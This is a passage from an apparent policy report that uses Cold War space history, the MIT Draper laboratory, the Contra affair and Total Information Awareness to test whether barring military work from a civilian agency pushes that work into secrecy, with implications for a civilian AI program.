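The movement of staff and money gives even less support to the argument. CORONA took its leaders from the U-2 project and its design from the Air Force. People did move between military and civilian space work in 1958, but mostly toward NASA. Most of the Naval Research Laboratory technicians who worked on Vanguard, the scientific satellite project that the administration had approved in 1955, transferred to what is now NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. (NASA also gained people and laboratories from the Army's rocket program.)

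GRAB comes closest to being an exception. The Naval Research Laboratory had discussed using Vanguard technology for electronic intelligence since at least 1957, and Reid Mayo, an engineer there, thought of the radar receiver in March 1958. When NASA took most of the Vanguard staff, the laboratory's research director decided that the Navy still needed its own space engineers and kept some of them in a new branch. Eisenhower approved Mayo's satellite in August 1959. Without NASA, the Vanguard team would probably have stayed together and built both scientific and spy satellites in the same laboratory. But the Navy would still have run the spy satellite and kept it secret, so the founding of NASA separated the scientists from the military work without making that work more secret.

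Oversight did fall sharply from WS-117L to CORONA. The Air Force had reported the details of WS-117L to Congress, which approved them, and reporters knew roughly what it was for. Very few people knew about CORONA, and its public description was false. But this loss of oversight came in February 1958, before NASA's charter existed. The next big step toward secrecy, the removal of Samos from the Air Force, came a few months after the loss of the U-2. If the charter had been pushing the work into secrecy, one would expect the changes to cluster around the summer and fall of 1958.

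The U-2 is the most useful comparison for judging what would have happened without the civil-military clause. The CIA built and flew it in secret with the Air Force, though no charter had barred anyone from building it. The realistic alternative to NASA was a space program run by the Pentagon, since Killian specifically wanted the new agency to be independent of direct Defense Department control. A Pentagon program would have had at least as much reason to keep its spy satellites secret. The displacement rate can't be estimated from this case, because there was hardly any military work inside a civilian program for the Space Act to displace.

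### Did NASA make the split permanent?

Someone who finds the displacement argument plausible can accept all of this and reply that the secret program's survival matters more than its origin. In 1958 CORONA's managers saw it as a stopgap until the more advanced WS-117L satellites were ready, but it flew until 1972, and a much larger secret organization grew up around it. On this view, the Space Act turned a temporary arrangement into a lasting one, because NASA was a space program that could be shown to the world, so the government no longer needed to bring the secret one into the open.

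The history of the U.S. space program gives the displacement argument some support. The clause separating civilian from military space activities survives almost word for word in the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of policy and purpose*. *The Second Great Divide* (Temple, 2015) describes three largely independent American space programs in the 1960s, run by NASA, the Air Force and the NRO. It also quotes advice that Lee DuBridge, the President's science adviser, gave Richard Nixon in April 1969, when the Air Force was developing a crewed space station, the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, partly for reconnaissance. DuBridge pointed out that a classified crewed mission would cause public relations and diplomatic trouble, and suggested leaving crewed flight to NASA, in the open, until the military had a clear need for it.

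This shows that officials did use NASA to decide what should be open and what should not. But it is poor evidence for displacement, because the Secretary of Defense cancelled the crewed military program that June rather than making it more secret. Temple thinks aircraft and uncrewed satellites had already taken over most of the program's purpose, so NASA's existence was at most a small part of the reason for the cancellation.

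A stronger objection to the reply is that the secrecy eased while the charter stayed the same. Carter acknowledged satellite photography in 1978, and the government acknowledged the NRO in 1992, just after the Cold War ended. Congress did not have to repeal the division between NASA and the Pentagon before either disclosure. If the charter had been keeping the programs secret, it is hard to see why it stopped doing so. Fear of Soviet interference fits the dates much better.

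The charter also did not keep military work out of NASA when both sides wanted it there. In the 1970s NASA needed the Pentagon's political support for the Space Shuttle, so it accepted a larger vehicle than its own missions required. In 1978 Carter directed that nearly all government payloads, military and civilian, should eventually fly on the Shuttle, with priority for national security missions. The Shuttle flew two dedicated classified missions before the *Challenger* accident in 1986 and eight more between 1988 and 1992, and NASA withheld information about them from the public. In this report's terms, the Shuttle was close to an integrated program, even though the law it operated under is often described as a firewall.

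The Shuttle also shows that integration can make the civilian side more secret. David calls it NASA's longest and deepest cooperation with the defense and intelligence agencies, and the only time NASA let their requirements determine the size of a spacecraft. The Pentagon later went back to its own rockets for practical reasons, without any change in the law. The Shuttle could not carry reconnaissance satellites from the California launch site to the orbits they needed, and after *Challenger* it did not fly for almost three years.

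NASA probably made it easier for Washington to keep a separate secret program, since it supplied most of the achievements that Americans wanted to see. But there is little sign that NASA's charter made the secret program larger, or that a single agency combining civilian and military space work would have disclosed it sooner.

### NASA as cover

NASA did help to hide secret work, continuing what its predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, had begun. The committee was a civilian research agency, and in March 1956 its director, Hugh Dryden, met with the CIA and the Air Force's weather service about the cover story for the U-2, which they would describe as a weather plane. Dryden became NASA's deputy administrator in 1958, and NASA kept supporting the story until the Soviets shot down Powers. The story's failure greatly embarrassed the agency.

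After this, NASA stayed out of public cover stories but kept advising on them in private. In June 1962 Dryden met with the CIA about the cover story for the A-12, the secret plane that was to replace the U-2. In 1963 the intelligence agencies set up a committee to prepare cover stories for reconnaissance vehicles, and NASA's associate administrator, Robert Seamans, served as a consultant.

The U-2 cover story needed only a civilian agency that people would believe. The CIA found NACA, Dryden's old agency, useful even though it had no equivalent of the Space Act's civil-military clause. A legal commitment to peaceful work may have made NASA a little more believable, and it certainly made exposure more damaging. That may be one reason the CORONA team used an Air Force project, Discoverer, as its cover. This suggests that a civilian AI program could be used as cover with or without a firewall,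 and that its managers would have a strong interest in refusing.

### Cameras, limits and shared data

Much of the contact between NASA and the secret programs involved no deception. NASA needed detailed photographs of the Moon to choose landing sites for the Apollo missions, and the best cameras belonged to the NRO. NASA officials began asking about them in 1961. In August 1963 the two sides signed an agreement that let NASA buy classified cameras, with an annex that set secrecy levels for about forty kinds of information. For its Lunar Orbiter probes, NASA then chose a Boeing design that used a camera from the cancelled Samos film-readout satellites.

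The first arrangement used separate open and secret contracts. The intelligence agencies soon doubted that NASA could keep the arrangement secure, and in 1964 they changed the rules so that the NRO would supply the hardware as classified equipment. As a backup, NASA also planned to send a crew around the Moon with a more powerful NRO camera. It cancelled the plan in 1967, after five Lunar Orbiters had taken the pictures NASA needed. Apollo 15, 16 and 17 carried a panoramic camera adapted from the U-2's and a mapping camera derived from CORONA's.

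In these cases the secret program was ahead and the civilian one borrowed from it. A firewalled AI program at the frontier would reverse the relationship, because the military would have more to gain from sharing. The space program is evidence that a civil-military clause does not stop sharing when both agencies want it, so a charter's transfer rules matter more than its statement of purpose.

The intelligence agencies also restricted what NASA could do. They worried that sharp civilian photographs would revive Soviet efforts to outlaw observation from space, or reveal how good American spy cameras were. In August 1965 the NRO and NASA agreed that NASA's cameras in low orbit would photograph the Earth at a resolution no better than about 20 meters, and that the NRO could review NASA's reconnaissance-related work. After Gemini astronauts photographed sensitive sites, the director of the CIA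 had intelligence officials check all astronaut photographs before NASA released them, a practice that lasted until 1975. From 1968 NASA also had to submit its planned photographic experiments before each crewed flight. There were exceptions, such as a camera on the Skylab space station that exceeded the resolution limit under special conditions. In 1978 Carter allowed resolutions as fine as 10 meters, case by case.

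These limits made NASA less open because the NRO had secrets to protect, but it is hard to blame the firewall for that. The limits protected satellites that would have existed anyway, and an integrated agency would have had the same secrets to keep, with more of its own staff involved in keeping them.

NASA sometimes resisted the Pentagon's demands for secrecy. In 1961 it refused to join the Pentagon in a satellite project to measure the Earth's shape until the Pentagon agreed that most of the data would be unclassified. The measurements helped to aim long-range missiles. A similar dispute began in 1975 over satellites whose radar could map variations in gravity at sea and so make submarine missiles more accurate. The Pentagon wanted NASA to encrypt the data to keep it from the Soviets. NASA refused, but agreed to restrict data from the waters where Soviet missile submarines operated. In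 May 1977 Carter ordered the release of all the data.

That dispute reached the President because NASA had its own administrator and a legal duty to share its results as widely as was practicable and appropriate. A civilian office inside the Pentagon could hardly have refused as NASA did. The data still improved the Navy's missiles, so the separation protected the openness of NASA's science but did not keep that science out of weapons.

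## Army and Air Force rocket programs before and after NASA

The spy satellites were secret, but much of the Pentagon's other rocket work in the same years was not. The Army and the Air Force built competing missiles and quarreled about them in public, and the Air Force twice tried to put its own pilots in orbit. From 1958 the Air Force operated alongside NASA, a civilian agency that left weapons to the Pentagon, which is the situation the displacement argument describes. But the Army and the Air Force were duplicating each other's work before NASA existed, and when it opened, the people and projects that moved mostly went from the military to NASA.

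### Thor and Jupiter

In late 1955 the Defense Department approved two intermediate-range missiles, each meant to fly about 1,500 miles. The Air Force would build Thor, and the Army would build Jupiter, at first with the Navy as a partner. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Missile Hoax*, which took the Air Force's side, presumed that officials expected the two designs to compete on technical merit. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Douglas SM-75/PGM-17A Thor* explains the decision more simply, as a result of the services competing for control of strategic missiles.

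That fits how the services behaved elsewhere. According to Time's *The Big Miss in Missiles*, the Air Force's Matador and the Navy's Regulus had practically the same range, speed and explosive power, and each cost $200 million to develop. Clifford Furnas, a former assistant secretary of defense for research, recalled that it had been nearly impossible to get the two services to work on a single missile.

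In November 1956 Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, tried to curb the rivalry by dividing up the work. He limited the Army to ground-to-ground missiles with a range of 200 miles and antiaircraft missiles with a range of 100 miles. This left the Army developing Jupiter, a missile it could not use. Jupiter was now supposed to be under Air Force control, but when the Army asked for the Air Force's requirements, General Osmond Ritland, an Air Force officer who had helped run the U-2 project, refused to send the documents, arguing that Wilson's memo contained no instructions for carrying it out.

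The Army publicly fought the ruling. Time's *A Real Big Brawl* describes an Army event in a hotel ballroom full of missiles and missile parts, where one general called the limits "arbitrary" and "dangerous" and the Secretary of the Army boasted that Jupiter was better than Thor. Time reported that shortly before Wilson retired in 1957, he told the heads of the two programs and his own missile adviser to merge the missiles into one. They never did so, and Thor went into service in England in 1959, while the Army's Jupiter ended up with the Air Force.

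Wilson's order barred military work, although it applied to a military service rather than a civilian agency. It moved control of a weapon from one organization to another, as the displacement argument would predict, but it did not make the weapon more secret. The Army had lost the decision and had good reason to complain publicly.

The Army's satellite work is a less reassuring example. The White House had forbidden the Army Ballistic Missile Agency to develop satellites because it wanted the country's first one to look as unmilitary as possible. The agency's rocket team, led by the German engineer Wernher von Braun, doubted that the approved project, the Navy's Vanguard, would succeed. Before Sputnik, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), an Army laboratory in California, had begun building what became Explorer I. *Invitation to Struggle*, Day's chapter in a NASA documentary history, describes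 this work as clandestine and forbidden. The Army received permission on November 8, 1957, and launched Explorer I, the first American satellite, on January 31, 1958.

In this case, a bar did lead people to hide work. But the work stayed inside the barred organization, which hid it from the Army's superiors, so this was evasion rather than displacement. The work was also for a scientific satellite, not a weapon. Still, the staff of a firewalled AI program could do the same if they thought the rule was a mistake.

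### What NASA took over

Eisenhower first responded to the rivalry by centralizing military space work. In February 1958 he told aides he deeply regretted that the missile program had gone to the separate services instead of the Secretary of Defense's office. That month he put the Pentagon's space projects under the new Advanced Research Projects Agency. According to Day, he still leaned toward keeping all American space work in the Pentagon then, because a civilian agency would duplicate it. According to Finan's history, he had already accepted the civilian agency by mid-December 1957. In March 1958 he announced that he would create it.

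NASA started with three aeronautics research centers, so it needed people who could build rockets and satellites, and the Army had them. JPL and the Explorer program moved to NASA on December 3, 1958. Von Braun's group took longer to move because it brought the Army a large budget and Army leaders were appalled that its new heavy rocket, Saturn, might go to the Air Force. Saturn moved to NASA in November 1959. The rest of von Braun's division followed between March and July 1960, including 150 German scientists and engineers, 3,900 of the missile agency's staff and 2,500 missile and satellite technicians.

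This was a transfer of military capacity to a civilian agency, the reverse of displacement. The military also lost less than the numbers suggest. In September 1959 the Pentagon planned to give Saturn to the Air Force, but officials decided the armed forces had no use for such a large rocket. Wilson's order had already taken long-range missiles away from the Army, so von Braun's team had no major weapon left to build there. As far as the record shows, the Army did not set up a secret replacement. *A History of United States National Security Space Management and Organization*, by Boehm, Baker and colleagues, dates the re-emergence of Army space programs to 1977.

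Eisenhower also assigned human spaceflight to NASA in August 1958, and the new agency gradually took over an Air Force plan to put a pilot into orbit in a simple capsule. Senior Air Force officers did not object much, because they still had a more ambitious crewed program.

Weather satellites come closest to displacement in this history. NASA took over the TIROS weather satellite from the Army and in October 1960 began negotiating with the Pentagon over a version for routine use. The head of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, wanted the Air Force to control it, partly to help plan reconnaissance flights. After several months the Air Force withdrew and started its own weather satellite program inside the NRO.

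This program was secret, started after the Space Act, and took a military task out of a joint project with a civilian agency. But the Act did not require any of this, since it expressly allowed joint projects. The Air Force left because it wanted control. A single agency might have prevented the split by putting both sides under one boss, though the satellites would then have served a secret reconnaissance program from inside that agency. Much of the story was still classified when Day wrote about it in the 1990s, so any conclusion is tentative.

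The Air Force also kept secrets from NASA. In December 1958, its officers met with NASA to compare plans for upper stages, the part of a rocket that carries a payload on to its final orbit. The officers did not mention Agena B, an upper stage they were considering for CORONA and Samos. NASA signed contracts for a similar stage called Vega and cancelled it a year later, after Agena B became known. The duplication cost $16 million, and government auditors mainly blamed the Air Force. A joint committee meant to prevent such waste had failed to do so.

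### Dyna-Soar

The Air Force's own crewed program was Dyna-Soar, short for "dynamic soaring", a winged spaceplane. The Air Force created it on October 10, 1957, six days after Sputnik, by combining three earlier studies. Day thinks it had everything Air Force officers expected of a space program except a clearly defined mission. Its supporters proposed using it for reconnaissance, destroying Soviet satellites, and dropping up to two nuclear warheads on the Soviet Union from almost any direction.

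NASA's Gemini, a spacecraft for practicing the maneuvers needed for a Moon landing, soon became a cheaper alternative. In 1962 Air Force officers began planning their own version, "Blue Gemini". Late that year McNamara surprised NASA by proposing to merge its Gemini office with the Air Force's and move the whole program to the Pentagon. James Webb, NASA's administrator, refused to share control because a military takeover could interfere with the Moon landing. The two sides settled for a joint planning board that changed little. Some Air Force officers also opposed the merger because they feared the Pentagon would cancel Dyna-Soar if it had Gemini.

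In March 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara met with officials from NASA and Boeing and raised the idea of using spacecraft for both NASA and Defense Department experiments. A NASA official warned that this might conflict with the Space Act, since NASA was not supposed to take part in weapons development. McNamara was scornful and said he would change the law if necessary.

McNamara cancelled Dyna-Soar on December 10, 1963. Its costs were rising, and uncrewed spacecraft could do some of its missions sooner and for less money. The bombing mission was not really needed, and after the Cuban missile crisis and the 1963 test ban treaty the administration did not like the image of a piloted bomber diving on Moscow from orbit. *Into the Unknown Together* (Erickson, 2005) reports that McNamara had also come to see Dyna-Soar as largely redundant with Gemini.

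### The Manned Orbiting Laboratory

The same day, as consolation, the Air Force got the Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL), a small space station that crews would reach in a version of the Gemini spacecraft. At first its only clear purpose was to find out whether people could do anything useful for the military in space.

MOL was public from the start. On August 25, 1965, President Johnson announced that the Pentagon would go ahead with developing it, as a way to learn what people could do in space and how that related to national defense. The government did not reveal the full extent of MOL's reconnaissance role until Outzen (2015) published the program's official history and an index to thousands of pages of declassified records in *The DORIAN Files Revealed*. But Day had already written in the 1990s about its large camera, which was meant to show details as small as four inches. He adds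 that the crew was supposed to send back intelligence almost at once, whereas CORONA's film could take more than a day to reach Washington.

Space.com's *Declassified* calls the "military usefulness" of astronauts the program's cover story and reconnaissance for the NRO its real purpose. That may be too simple for the early years, when the Air Force did want to test how useful a crew would be, but by the late 1960s the public description hid the main mission. As with Discoverer, the cover was a public military program, not a civilian agency.

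MOL's publicity became a problem for its managers. Vice President Humphrey complained in 1968 that it could not fly without "Walter Cronkite looking over your shoulder", a reference to the famous television newsman. Members of Congress from Florida demanded to know why it would launch from California. The NRO's uncrewed satellites were also expensive but did not face this kind of questioning.

President Nixon cancelled MOL in June 1969, after the program had spent $1.56 billion over five and a half years without launching a crew. The National Reconnaissance Office's *History of MOL* gives three reasons: the cost of the Vietnam War, the perception that MOL duplicated NASA's work, and better uncrewed satellites. MOL also competed with CORONA's successor for money within the NRO.

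Historians weigh these reasons differently. *The Evolution of the NASA-DoD Relationship from Sputnik to the Lunar Landing* (Erickson, 1997) attributes the cancellation "largely" to perceived duplication of NASA, while Day emphasizes the budget and the rival satellites. Temple's account suggests that better uncrewed satellites were probably enough to end the reconnaissance mission. NASA did more to weaken MOL's other justification, learning how people work in orbit, because it was already doing that. Erickson also concludes that NASA did not urge the cancellation of either Air Force program.

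### Were the crewed programs displaced?

The Air Force began Dyna-Soar before Congress passed the Space Act, so the program fails the first of the four tests for a precedent. Thor and Jupiter also fail it, because they began almost three years before the Act. MOL passes because it began five years after the Act, and is the only one of the four programs for which displacement is a serious possibility.

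The case for displacement depends on McNamara's failed attempt to take over Gemini and make it serve both NASA and the Pentagon. NASA refused, and a year later the Air Force had a separate space station program, the Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL), that used Gemini hardware. Without an independent civilian agency, a combined Gemini program might well have carried out some of MOL's experiments. But Webb's main argument was about the Moon landing, not the law, and the two agencies later agreed to share flight opportunities on Apollo and MOL. The reconnaissance mission would probably have stayed with the NRO anyway.

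The other tests give little support to displacement. Equipment went from NASA to MOL, but NASA did not lose a group of weapons designers, and some MOL astronauts moved to NASA when the program ended. Oversight did not clearly fall either. Satellite reconnaissance was already secret before MOL, and MOL drew more questions from Congress and the press than the NRO's other satellites ever did.

No other crewed military program took MOL's place. By 1983 a committee of Air Force scientific advisers thought that a space station might be useful for research but did not justify major military involvement. In that sense the displacement rate for crewed military spaceflight was about zero. Reconnaissance continued with uncrewed satellites that were more secret than MOL, but the NRO had been flying those since before MOL began.

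NASA's main effect on the Air Force was to take away its easiest arguments for space projects. In 1961 Webb and McNamara listed four possible reasons for a space project: scientific knowledge, commercial or civilian value, military need and national prestige. Since NASA had the science and the prestige, the Air Force had to show a military need for people in orbit, and it never did. A civilian program therefore helped to prevent some military work, a benefit that the break-even calculation leaves out. This benefit doesn't strictly come from the firewall, though, because an integrated NASA would have made Dyna-Soar look just as redundant.

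The same pressure would be weaker on military AI, because the Pentagon has much clearer uses for AI than the Air Force had for astronauts. It might still affect some projects, such as a second government program to train a general-purpose model from scratch, which critics could call duplication. A program that adapted an existing model for targeting or cyber operations would be much easier to defend.

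## What happened when existing military work was barred

NASA had hardly any weapons work for the Space Act to move, so its history is weak evidence about the effects of banning such work. Three other American cases are better evidence. In 1969 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) stopped accepting new weapons contracts at a laboratory that designed missile guidance. In 1984 Congress cut off military aid to rebels in Nicaragua, and in 2003 it closed a Pentagon data-mining program. The European Union's research program differs from these cases because it has always been civilian and has an openly funded military counterpart.

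### The missile laboratory at MIT

Charles Stark Draper, an MIT engineering professor, founded the Instrumentation Laboratory in the early 1930s and later made it the leading center for inertial guidance. An inertial system uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track a vehicle's movements, so it needs no outside signal that an enemy could jam. The laboratory designed such systems for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon submarine missiles and for the Apollo spacecraft. According to the laboratory's own history, *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), Apollo's motion-sensing unit was a slightly modified version of the one in Polaris.

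At the height of the Apollo program, the laboratory had more than 2,000 employees, about half of them on NASA contracts. The Pentagon supplied about $27 million a year, or half the budget, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969). This was close to an integrated program, with one director overseeing work on both the Moon landing and submarine missiles.

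As opposition to the Vietnam War grew, many students and some faculty turned against the missile work. They held a research stoppage on March 4, 1969, and that spring MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a panel to review the university's ties to its two military research centers, the Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory. According to the American Institute of Physics, which catalogs the panel's records, the panel was to consider what the laboratories meant for MIT's teaching and research and for its "service to the nation".

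The panel had trouble deciding what counted as weapons work, and the drafters of a firewall would have the same trouble. According to Time's *Universities*, all the members thought that Poseidon had moved beyond basic research and no longer belonged in a university laboratory, but they split over a project on vertical-takeoff aircraft. The majority defended it because such aircraft might speed up travel between cities and the project was far from a production prototype. Panel member Noam Chomsky, the MIT linguist and antiwar writer, objected that the aircraft would mainly help put down insurgencies in other countries.

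### Chomsky's case for keeping the laboratories

Chomsky also appears to have made an early form of the displacement argument. In May 1968, when Columbia University was in turmoil partly over its membership in the Institute for Defense Analyses, a military research organization, he told a forum there that forcing the institute off university campuses would gain nothing. He thought his job was to change the minds of the people who did war research. His position surprised many in the audience, according to the student newspaper's report, which Knight (2016) reprints in *Campus best place to keep an eye on the military*.

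Chomsky took the same view of MIT's laboratories. At a London conference in 2017, he recalled that in 1969 one side wanted to cut the formal tie between MIT and the laboratories, while he and a small group of students wanted to keep it. If the laboratories left, he said, everything would go on "exactly as before without visibility". If they stayed, they would be a constant subject of teaching and protest, which might eventually end the weapons work. Knight (2017) transcribed these remarks in *Chomsky on War Research at MIT* to criticize them. Chomsky was recalling events from almost fifty years earlier, but the Columbia report shows that he was already arguing along these lines at the time.

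Chomsky accepted that the state would get its weapons research done somewhere and that work done elsewhere would be harder to watch. Unlike the version of the argument in this report, his was aimed at ending the work, and he valued visibility as a means to that. Knight reports that Chomsky's separate statement to the panel recommended that the laboratories do only "defensive and deterrent" research and stay out of counterinsurgency and the actual development of weapons. If MIT had adopted that rule, the Navy would probably have taken some of its guidance work to another contractor, causing some of the displacement Chomsky was worried about.

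Other opponents of the war disliked Chomsky's position. Stephen Shalom, a student activist at the time, later objected that most radical students "wanted the war research stopped" in both independent and affiliated laboratories. Michael Albert, then the student president, described Chomsky's position as preserving war research with modest amendments. Their objection is strong if MIT could have ended the work by refusing it, but the Navy had other possible suppliers.

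Knight also doubts the argument, but because being close to a university did not make military work very visible. He reports that twelve of MIT's leading scientists had helped design the McNamara Line, a barrier of sensors, mines and cluster bombs between North and South Vietnam, and that the panel never learned of it. But the scientists seem to have done this as outside advisers to the government, so the example may be better evidence about faculty consulting than about how much people could learn about the laboratories. More than 500 students and academics worked in MIT's military laboratories, so there were many potential witnesses, even if secrecy rules stopped many of them from talking.

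### The laboratory leaves

In October 1969 MIT announced that it would take no new contracts for weapons or weapons development, though it might still advance technology with defense applications. It also replaced Draper with Charles Miller, a civil engineer who had applied computers to urban problems. Draper told reporters that he did not object to a laboratory for urban problems but saw no reason to tear down the existing one. He predicted that some investigators would leave MIT for better-paid work because there was too little money for civilian projects.

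According to an antiwar account from 1969 that Knight reprints, the new rule let the laboratories finish every existing project and do anything short of the final development of a weapon. That would have allowed early research on missiles with several warheads. The same account cites a memo in which Miller told Johnson that money to convert the laboratory to civilian work was not forthcoming and called conversion a "misleading illusion". The writer was hostile to MIT's administration, but Draper, who was on the opposite side, had said much the same about money.

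MIT renamed the laboratory after Draper in 1970 and ran it as a separate division until July 1, 1973, when it became an independent nonprofit corporation. By then Draper, who had told The New York Times that he was "fired", was back at the laboratory.

The missile work continued. According to the company history *Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, Inc*, the Navy asked the laboratory to design the guidance system for Trident I, the next submarine missile. Draper's *Navy Strategic Systems* dates the start of work on Trident II guidance to 1981. As far as the public record shows, the displacement rate for missile guidance was close to 1. The main thing that stopped was MIT's attempt to turn the laboratory toward civilian research. MIT also lost the NASA work, because the whole laboratory left.

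Chomsky was therefore right that the work would go on, but it remained publicly visible. *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, Wiltshire's article in The Harvard Crimson, reported that the laboratory's 1979 annual report listed Trident I and cruise missiles and described guidance for the Air Force's and Navy's strategic systems as its principal business. A third of its directors had MIT affiliations. More than 300 MIT students worked, studied or did research there in a year, and protesters handed out leaflets at the building every Monday. MIT's catalog described the same work only as guidance and control of aerospace and marine vehicles, so a student would have learned more about the missiles from the independent laboratory than from the university.

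MIT did lose the power to stop the work. Until 1973 it could refuse a contract, as it did in principle in October 1969, and faculty and students could press it to refuse more. But once MIT used that power, the laboratory left and took its Navy contracts with it. Because the Navy decided whether the work would be done at all, a university panel could decide only whether MIT would do it.

Lincoln Laboratory is a rough comparison, because it stayed with MIT and kept doing military research. In 1986 MIT's president asked a faculty committee to look at the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. MIT News reported the committee's finding that the initiative paid for a major fraction of Lincoln's program but only a minor fraction of research on campus. Lincoln still took part in a controversial weapons program, but because it had stayed with MIT, the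 faculty had a formal way to examine and report on the work. This supports Chomsky's view of visibility only modestly, since Draper was publishing its main projects anyway.

Stanford had a similar dispute over the Stanford Research Institute, which did contract research for the government and industry. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, describes how a student-run college published a detailed account of "war research" in April 1967, with the institute at the top of its list. Some protesters later asked Stanford to control the institute more tightly rather than let it go, which was close to Chomsky's position. The trustees separated it from the university in 1970 and, as at MIT, the military research continued. Whether outsiders could see less of the institute's work afterward is much less clear than at MIT.

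### Aid to the Contras

The clearest example of barred work moving into secrecy is U.S. military aid to the Contras, though it involved a war and not laboratory research. The Contras were rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA armed them in the early 1980s. Congress limited this aid through a series of laws named after Representative Edward Boland. The strictest, passed in October 1984, barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from supporting military operations in Nicaragua.

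President Reagan wanted the aid to continue. His National Security Council staff, which normally coordinates policy rather than running operations, took over the CIA's role. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the staff, worked with private companies to buy weapons and fly them to the Contras. According to the congressional committees that later investigated, the President and his staff secretly raised $34 million from other governments between mid-1984 and early 1986. Congress had appropriated $24 million in the last year before the ban, so the secret money roughly replaced the public money. North also funded the Contras with profits from secret arms sales to Iran.

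Before the ban, the congressional intelligence committees knew about the CIA's operation and controlled its budget. Afterward they did not know who was running the supply network or where its money came from, and the President's national security adviser assured Congress in 1985 that his staff was obeying the law. The network became public in late 1986, after Nicaraguan forces shot down one of its planes and captured a crew member.

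The Contra case is a poor model for a civilian firewall, because the Boland laws tried to end US military support rather than assign it to a different agency. To continue it, the President's staff had to hide it from Congress. Under a firewall like NASA's, the Pentagon could openly do the work barred from the civilian program and ask Congress for the money. The case is more relevant to a law that barred the whole government from some kind of military AI, especially if the President strongly opposed the law.

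### Total Information Awareness

John Poindexter, a Navy admiral and Reagan's national security adviser from late 1985, was one of the officials who approved North's use of the Iranian money. In 2002 he was running an office at the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the successor to the agency that had supervised military space projects in 1958. His main project, Total Information Awareness, aimed to find terrorists by searching huge amounts of government and private data for suspicious patterns. The searches could have covered Americans' travel, purchases and other personal records.

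Most of this research was unclassified. DARPA described it on a public website, and the Pentagon sent Congress a long report on it in May 2003. Journalists and civil liberties groups used this information to criticize the project in detail. The project was already military, so the ban that followed did not separate a civilian program from military work. But this case is the closest of these to what the displacement argument describes, because Congress barred a relatively open program from doing work that intelligence agencies still wanted.

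In September 2003 Congress closed Poindexter's office and cut off money for the program. But the same appropriations act exempted tools for analyzing foreign intelligence about terrorism, and described them only in a classified annex. Agencies could use those tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence work that was wholly overseas or wholly directed at non-US citizens. Congress also let DARPA keep a few less controversial projects, such as automatic translation.

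Sniffen (2004) of the Associated Press reported a few months later that some of Poindexter's projects had gone to intelligence offices. Congress had also left alone a similar $64 million program at the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a little-known office at NSA headquarters, even though it employed some of the same researchers.

Two years later, Harris (2006), in *TIA Lives On*, a National Journal article, identified two important parts that had moved to ARDA. Schneier (2006), in *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness*, summarizes what they were:

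- The Information Awareness Prototype System, which would have tied together all the program's tools for extracting, analyzing and sharing information, became "Basketball".
- Genoa II, software to help analysts and decision makers anticipate and prevent attacks, became "Topsail".

Harris found that funding for the projects that moved stayed intact, often under the same contracts, and that the new names were apparently meant to hide what the projects were. The original prototype contract was worth $19 million and a Genoa II contract was worth $3.7 million, according to PR Watch's *TIA's Different Names, Same Spy Games*. Two officials had separately told Newsweek that the core of the program survived as Topsail, according to SourceWatch.

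After the move, people outside the intelligence committees could see far less of the research. They had been able to read DARPA's own descriptions of it, but now relied on anonymous sources. In an exchange from a February 2006 Senate hearing that Democracy Now! broadcast, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, asked three senior officials whether several of Poindexter's projects had gone to intelligence agencies. General Michael Hayden, the former head of the NSA, offered to answer only in closed session. Wyden may have already known the answer and wanted it on the public record.

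The move also seems to have hurt the program's privacy research. Poindexter's office had paid for work on software that would hide people's identities from an analyst until the analyst had authority to see them, and that would keep a record of each search. Harris wrote, in a passage that Daily Kos reproduced, that the prototype's privacy technologies "may have been discontinued or scaled back" at ARDA. If so, the plausible reason is that critics had pushed for them and could no longer see the program. AI safety research might be lost the same way if Congress barred the military work it accompanied and nobody required the new program to continue it. But Harris's claim is too tentative to support a general lesson, and the classified record could show that ARDA kept some of the privacy tools.

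Newsweek's report was less gloomy, suggesting that the outcry over Total Information Awareness had made programs like Topsail less intrusive on civil liberties than the NSA's separate surveillance program. That is a low standard, since the NSA program intercepted some Americans' international communications without warrants. Still, the public fight may have influenced the people running the projects, and Congress's limits on using the tools against Americans carried over with the funding.

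It is harder to know how much of the move the ban caused. DARPA usually develops technology for other agencies, and it had been testing its prototypes with the Army's intelligence command, so the tools might well have ended up in classified programs within a few years even if Congress had left Poindexter's office alone. ARDA's existing program would have continued either way, which makes it a case of coexistence. The ban probably moved the two projects out of public view several years earlier than otherwise, and it may have ended funding for the privacy work.

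Congress also chose this outcome. The lawmakers who wrote the classified annex had approved a version of the work, though the usual summary is that Congress killed the program and the intelligence agencies revived it behind lawmakers' backs. The compromise gave members who opposed the data mining a public victory while letting its supporters keep the tools. Congress could easily make the same compromise over a firewall for AI.

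### Europe's separate defense fund

The European Union has a separate military program that outsiders can see. The EU's main research program, Horizon Europe, has a budget of about €95 billion for 2021 to 2027, and its founding regulation requires an "exclusive focus on civil applications". Earlier EU research programs had the same restriction. Researchers can still receive money for technology that might have military uses, as long as the project itself has a civilian aim.

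Military research goes to the European Defence Fund, an EU program that, like Horizon Europe, has its own regulation. It has about €8 billion for the same seven years. Each year the European Commission publishes the topics and the money available, companies and laboratories from several countries bid together, and the Commission announces the winners. The regulation bars the fund from supporting autonomous weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control, apart from some defensive systems. The NRO and the moved parts of Total Information Awareness had no obvious equivalent of this limit.

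The European Defence Fund is an open military counterpart to Horizon Europe, but it is weak evidence against the displacement argument because Horizon Europe's civilian rule did not push out any existing weapons projects. The EU created the fund with new money because governments were worried about Russia and wanted European arms companies to cooperate. Without the civilian rule, the EU might have put some defense research inside Horizon, so there may be some displacement in a weak sense. Most European military research is still national, and much of it is secret.

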